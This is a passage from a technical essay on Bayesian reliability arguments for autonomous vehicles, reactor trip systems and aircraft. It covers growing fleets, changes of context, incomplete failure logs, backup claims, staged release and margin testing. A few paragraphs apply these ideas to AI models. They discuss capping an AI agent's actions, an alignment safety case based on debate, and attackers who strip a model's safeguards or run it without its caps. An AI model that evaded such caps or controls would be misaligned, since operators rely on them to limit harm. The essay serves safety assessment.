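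If the number of vehicles stays constant, operation accumulates in step with the calendar. Two months into a one-year pilot, a company with a clean record could be 95% sure of the remaining ten months. A growing fleet uses up its period of confidence faster. When a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven increases with the square of the time, because there are more vehicles and the older ones have been running for longer. A future period with five times the past operation brings the total to six times what it was. If *t* is the time elapsed and *h* the further time covered, then

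(*t* + *h*)² = 6*t*², so *h* = (√6 − 1) × *t* ≈ 1.45*t*

After a clean year, the company can be 95% sure that nearly another year and a half will also be clean, at any constant rate of production.

| Confidence beforehand that there are no faults | Further operation covered at 95% | Further time covered if the fleet grows steadily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 5 times past operation | 1.45 times elapsed time |
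| 82% | 1 times | 0.41 times |
| 72% | 0.5 times | 0.22 times |
| 50% | 0.2 times | 0.1 times |
| 10% | 0.04 times | 0.02 times |

A sudden increase in production shortens the period. If the company opens a second, identical factory after five clean years, the period falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. If use grows exponentially, the period never lengthens. When total use doubles every month, as it might for a popular online service, the total reaches six times its present level in 2.6 months, however long the service has been running.

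An assessor predicting how a future period will go should not reuse the worst-case prior for a claim about a rate. For the one-in-a-billion claim, that prior places the 8% of doubt just above one in a billion. It would put the chance of 50,000 more clean trips at 99.9996%, when the actual worst case after 10,000 clean trips is 95%. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who make this mistake are too optimistic while believing they are cautious.

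For a system with a single, constant probability of failure per demand (pfd), a simpler approach is to treat the average pfd as the true one. Strigini and Wright (2014) proved in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* that this never overstates the chance of getting through a series of demands without a failure. It can overstate that chance for a system of several components that fail independently.

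### What has to stay the same

These predictions apply only if the vehicle, its use and its surroundings do not change. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine. It is much less realistic for a car on public roads that receives frequent software updates. For such a car, the method covers only the time between updates, unless the developer can show that each change leaves the car at least as safe as before.

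The starting confidence is also hard to justify. Nobody can be 90% sure that a complex driving system based on machine learning has no faults. That confidence is more plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when the car approaches a fixed obstacle too quickly. Even careful developers are sometimes badly wrong. The space shuttle's early software, for example, had on each flight a one in 67 chance of failing to start.

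The argument fails after a single mishap, which proves that the system has a fault. Because the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty system might be, the worst compatible pfd is then close to 1. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can regain confidence only by having made more detailed assertions at the start, for example that the pfd is very probably small even if it isn't zero. Even a satisfactory system will eventually have a mishap if enough people use it. If the acceptable rate is one in 100 million trips, a fleet that exactly meets it has about a 10% chance of a mishap in its first ten million trips. The method therefore suits a small fleet throughout its life, or a large one early in its life.

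Strigini accepts that the assumption of no change is usually false, but in a mailing-list discussion (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025) defended calculations that rely on it as a test under the best possible conditions. If a record would be too short to support a claim even if all of it were relevant, it is certainly too short when only part of it is.

The formulas also treat each trip or test as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successes tend to come in runs. As clean tests accumulate, worst-case confidence in a pfd of 0.0001 rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. The testers may have chosen easy demands, or the test oracle may be unable to recognise a failure. In either case a bad system would pass any number of tests,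 so a long enough clean run is better evidence of faulty testing than of good software. An assessor who sees confidence start to fall should check the tests before running more.

The assumption of no change fails completely when there are attackers, because a newly discovered weakness can raise the chance of failure from almost zero to almost 100% within a day. If attackers have a 20% chance of a breakthrough each year, as in the earlier example, 95% confidence in the system over the next five years falls to about 31%.

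### Carrying evidence from one environment to another

Under strict rules, engineers would discard a system's whole operating record whenever its environment changed. That wastes evidence if there is good reason to think the new environment is no more dangerous than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer.

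The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios, and makes three assertions:

- With 80% confidence, it fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80% confidence, the same limit holds in summer.
- With 90% confidence, it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

The reason for the third assertion is that difficult conditions, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones.

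Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate 84.4% confidence in the claim from 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so the old winter evidence is worth about an eighth as much as the same amount of new summer evidence.

The benefit levels off because the winter record can remove only part of the doubt. If the car were equally unsafe in both seasons, a long winter without a failure would be surprising, so such a winter makes that possibility less likely. But if the car is safe in winter and dangerous in summer, the assessor should expect a winter without failures, so no amount of winter driving can reduce the doubt that summer is worse.

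The percentages are less reliable than this reasoning. An assessor could satisfy all three assertions while putting 80% of the belief about summer at exactly one in 10,000 and 20% just above one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, that assessor would be 82.7% confident, so 84.4% is not the true worst case. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the cause of the difference is hard to find.

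The example also gives no basis for deriving 90% confidence from the figures of 14% and 9%. Having fewer difficult scenarios doesn't guarantee fewer failures. If the car failed twice as often in summer's difficult conditions as in winter's, perhaps because of glare from a low sun, those conditions would cause more failures in summer than in winter, since 9% × 2 is more than 14%.

Zhao and colleagues show how much the required mileage depends on this judgement. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to claim with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million miles in the second city, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice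 what the first city required because the assessor began with a direct reason to think the car safe in the first city and has only a comparison for the second.

More clean miles in the first city can increase the number of miles the car has to drive in the second, because the assessor increasingly suspects that the first city is unusually easy. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

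Comparing the weather or traffic in two cities gives no information about attackers. If nobody tried to fool the car's sensors in the first city, a clean record there is weak evidence that the car will be safe in a city where somebody does.

### What the operating record leaves out

All these methods require an accurate record of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study records that are correct but lack detail. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The log may or may not show which kind of failure occurred.

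Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it can greatly change how much further evidence is needed. In one of the paper's cases, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows only that there was a failure would calculate that around 10 billion more correct decisions are enough to restore 95% confidence. An assessor who knows which type it was needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. Under weaker starting assertions, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

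An assessor who knows only the total number of failures gets a more optimistic answer here than one who also knows their types. This counterintuitive result arises because a good monitor might make only one kind of mistake. If a good monitor could raise false alarms but would practically never miss a danger, then a single missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of failure cannot draw that conclusion. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of failure types that fits the total, and using the lowest.

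They do not model records with wrong entries or missing failures. If a log misses half of all failures, for example, 4,600 demands with no recorded failure support a pfd of at most 0.002 at 99% confidence, rather than the 0.001 that a complete log would support.

Failures can be hard to identify even with complete sensor data. When a monitor brakes and the car stops safely, engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise to decide whether the braking was necessary. An attacker who gains access may also be able to alter the log.

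### Backup claims

The methods described so far improve with experience, so they don't help passengers on a new aircraft's first flight. In presentation slides from June 2025, Strigini suggests reducing the initial risk with a "backup claim", a weaker limit that would still hold if the main claim were wrong. For example, a manufacturer might claim that the probability of an accident is at most one in ten million per flight, and add that other facts would keep it below one in 10,000 even if the first claim were wrong.

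The backup claim would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. Regulators still like to see such material, and Strigini thinks they are right. The table shows why by giving the worst-case chance of an accident on the next flight for an assessor who is 90% sure of the main claim. In the last column, the assessor is also certain of the backup claim.

| Accident-free flights so far | Main claim only | With the backup claim |
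| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 7 million |

The backup claim reduces the risk on the first flight by a factor of 10,000. It stops helping after about 10,000 accident-free flights, because that record alone makes an accident rate above one in 10,000 unlikely.

The assessor has to be much more certain of the backup claim than of the main claim. If the assessor were only 99% sure of the backup, there could still be a 1% chance that the aircraft is one that would crash on every flight, so the worst-case probability of a crash on the first flight would be about one in 100. The two claims also need separate evidence, for the same reason as the two legs of the trip-system argument.

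Safety cases for AI models can also include backup claims. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer will usually have less confidence in the claim that a model poses no cyber-risk than in a claim that limits the probability of damage above a stated amount. The weaker claim could serve as a backup only if the facts supporting it would still hold if the stronger claim were false. For example, an attacker who removes a model's safeguards may remove the basis for both claims.

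### Restricting use and releasing in stages

An operator who cannot justify a low probability of failure may be able to limit the damage each failure does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) takes this approach with an AI agent. It argues that the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases, and that the developer will use it only where errors at that rate could not cause an unacceptable outcome.

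Suppose a company lets an AI model approve up to 1,000 refunds a day, each for at most $100. If the company estimates that one approval in 1,000 is a mistake, its expected loss is at most $100 a day. If that estimate is wrong and every approval is a mistake, the company loses at most $100,000 a day. The $100,000 limit depends on the software that enforces the caps, not on any test of the model.

Such limits work well only when the harm from separate errors simply adds up. According to the sketch, its method might not catch errors that are harmless one at a time but harmful together. Someone also has to keep the system within its restrictions. For example, an attacker might steal the model and run it without the cap. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who prevents intentional abuse of an autonomous system and who deals with the system when it leaves its specified environment.

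Staged release limits the number of people exposed while there is still little evidence that the system is safe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) observe that operators usually introduce new types of system gradually, and that safe operation rightly reassures people, but that formal approval doesn't take this into account. The calculation for future periods gives one way to plan the stages. With 92% initial confidence that there are no faults, each stage can contain five times as many trips as all the earlier stages together. After a pilot of 1,000 clean trips, the next three stages could bring the total to 6,000, 36,000 and 216,000, and a fourth could take it past a million.

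Before each of those four stages, the company can be at least 95% sure that the stage will be free of mishaps. The chance of a mishap at any time was never more than 8%, so the four 5% doubts do not add up to 20%. The pilot has no earlier record to support it, so the company should run it in the safest conditions and with the fewest people it can.

If the system has a fault, releasing it in stages limits the harm. Suppose the fault causes a mishap once in 10,000 trips, and investigators need a month to find the cause. A company that began with a million trips a month would have about 100 mishaps in that time. With staged release, the first mishap would probably come during the stage that ends at 36,000 trips or the one after it, and the company could stop the trips at once.

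The early stages of a release must resemble the later ones. A summer trial provides no experience of ice, and careful volunteers may use a product differently from the general public. Attackers have good reason to wait until a system is widely used before exploiting a weakness, so a trial without attacks is poor evidence that there will be none later. A developer that lets anyone download an AI model cannot release it in stages, because the developer cannot limit how many people use the copies.

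### Testing beyond the assumed range

Engineers often allow for a wrong assumption by testing in harsher conditions than they expect. Salako and colleagues explain that this supports a claim about ordinary service when testers increase the share of the kinds of demand that the system handles worst and leave the demands within each kind unchanged. The overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the average of the pfds for each kind, weighted by how often each kind occurs, so it must be at least as high in the tests as in service.

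In the example of the two reactors, leaking valves cause 60% of demands at the aged reactor and 5% at the new one. If the operator tests the trip system with the aged reactor's mix and finds no failures in 4,600 demands, the limit of 0.001 should also hold at the new reactor. But the operator must be right that leaking valves cause the hardest demands. If the system were most likely to fail on demands caused by control rods, the tests would be easier than service at the new reactor, because control rods cause 10% of demands at the aged reactor and 15% at the new one.

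A single demand may be more extreme than anyone assumed, and changing the mix of demands does not show what would happen then. Safety may decline gradually beyond the assumed range, or it may be lost at once, which nuclear engineers call a cliff edge. Ariane 5's inertial unit and the flooded equipment at Fukushima both failed abruptly. A 20% margin therefore gives little reassurance if safety would be lost at 21%.

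To find such a cliff, the operator has to test at several points beyond the assumed limit. Suppose the safety case assumes that reactor pressure never rises faster than 2 bar per second. The operator could simulate rises of 2.2, 2.5 and 3 bar per second. If the trip system takes slightly longer to respond each time, a small error in the assumption will do little harm. If it responds normally at 2.2 but fails every time at 2.5, there is a cliff between them. The operator then has to locate it and either redesign the system to move it further from the assumed limit or show that pressure cannot rise that fast.

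These tests cover only the quantities someone thought to vary. A system might cope with a fast rise in pressure or a faulty sensor, but not both together. An abrupt change, such as a new type of fuel, can also push the reactor outside the range the operator tested.

An attacker who learns which small change in conditions would sharply increase the risk can try to cause that change. A barrier that does not depend on the computer is more useful against this kind of attack. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure even if an intruder has taken control of the trip system through the plant's network, although a person inside the plant could still tamper with the valve.
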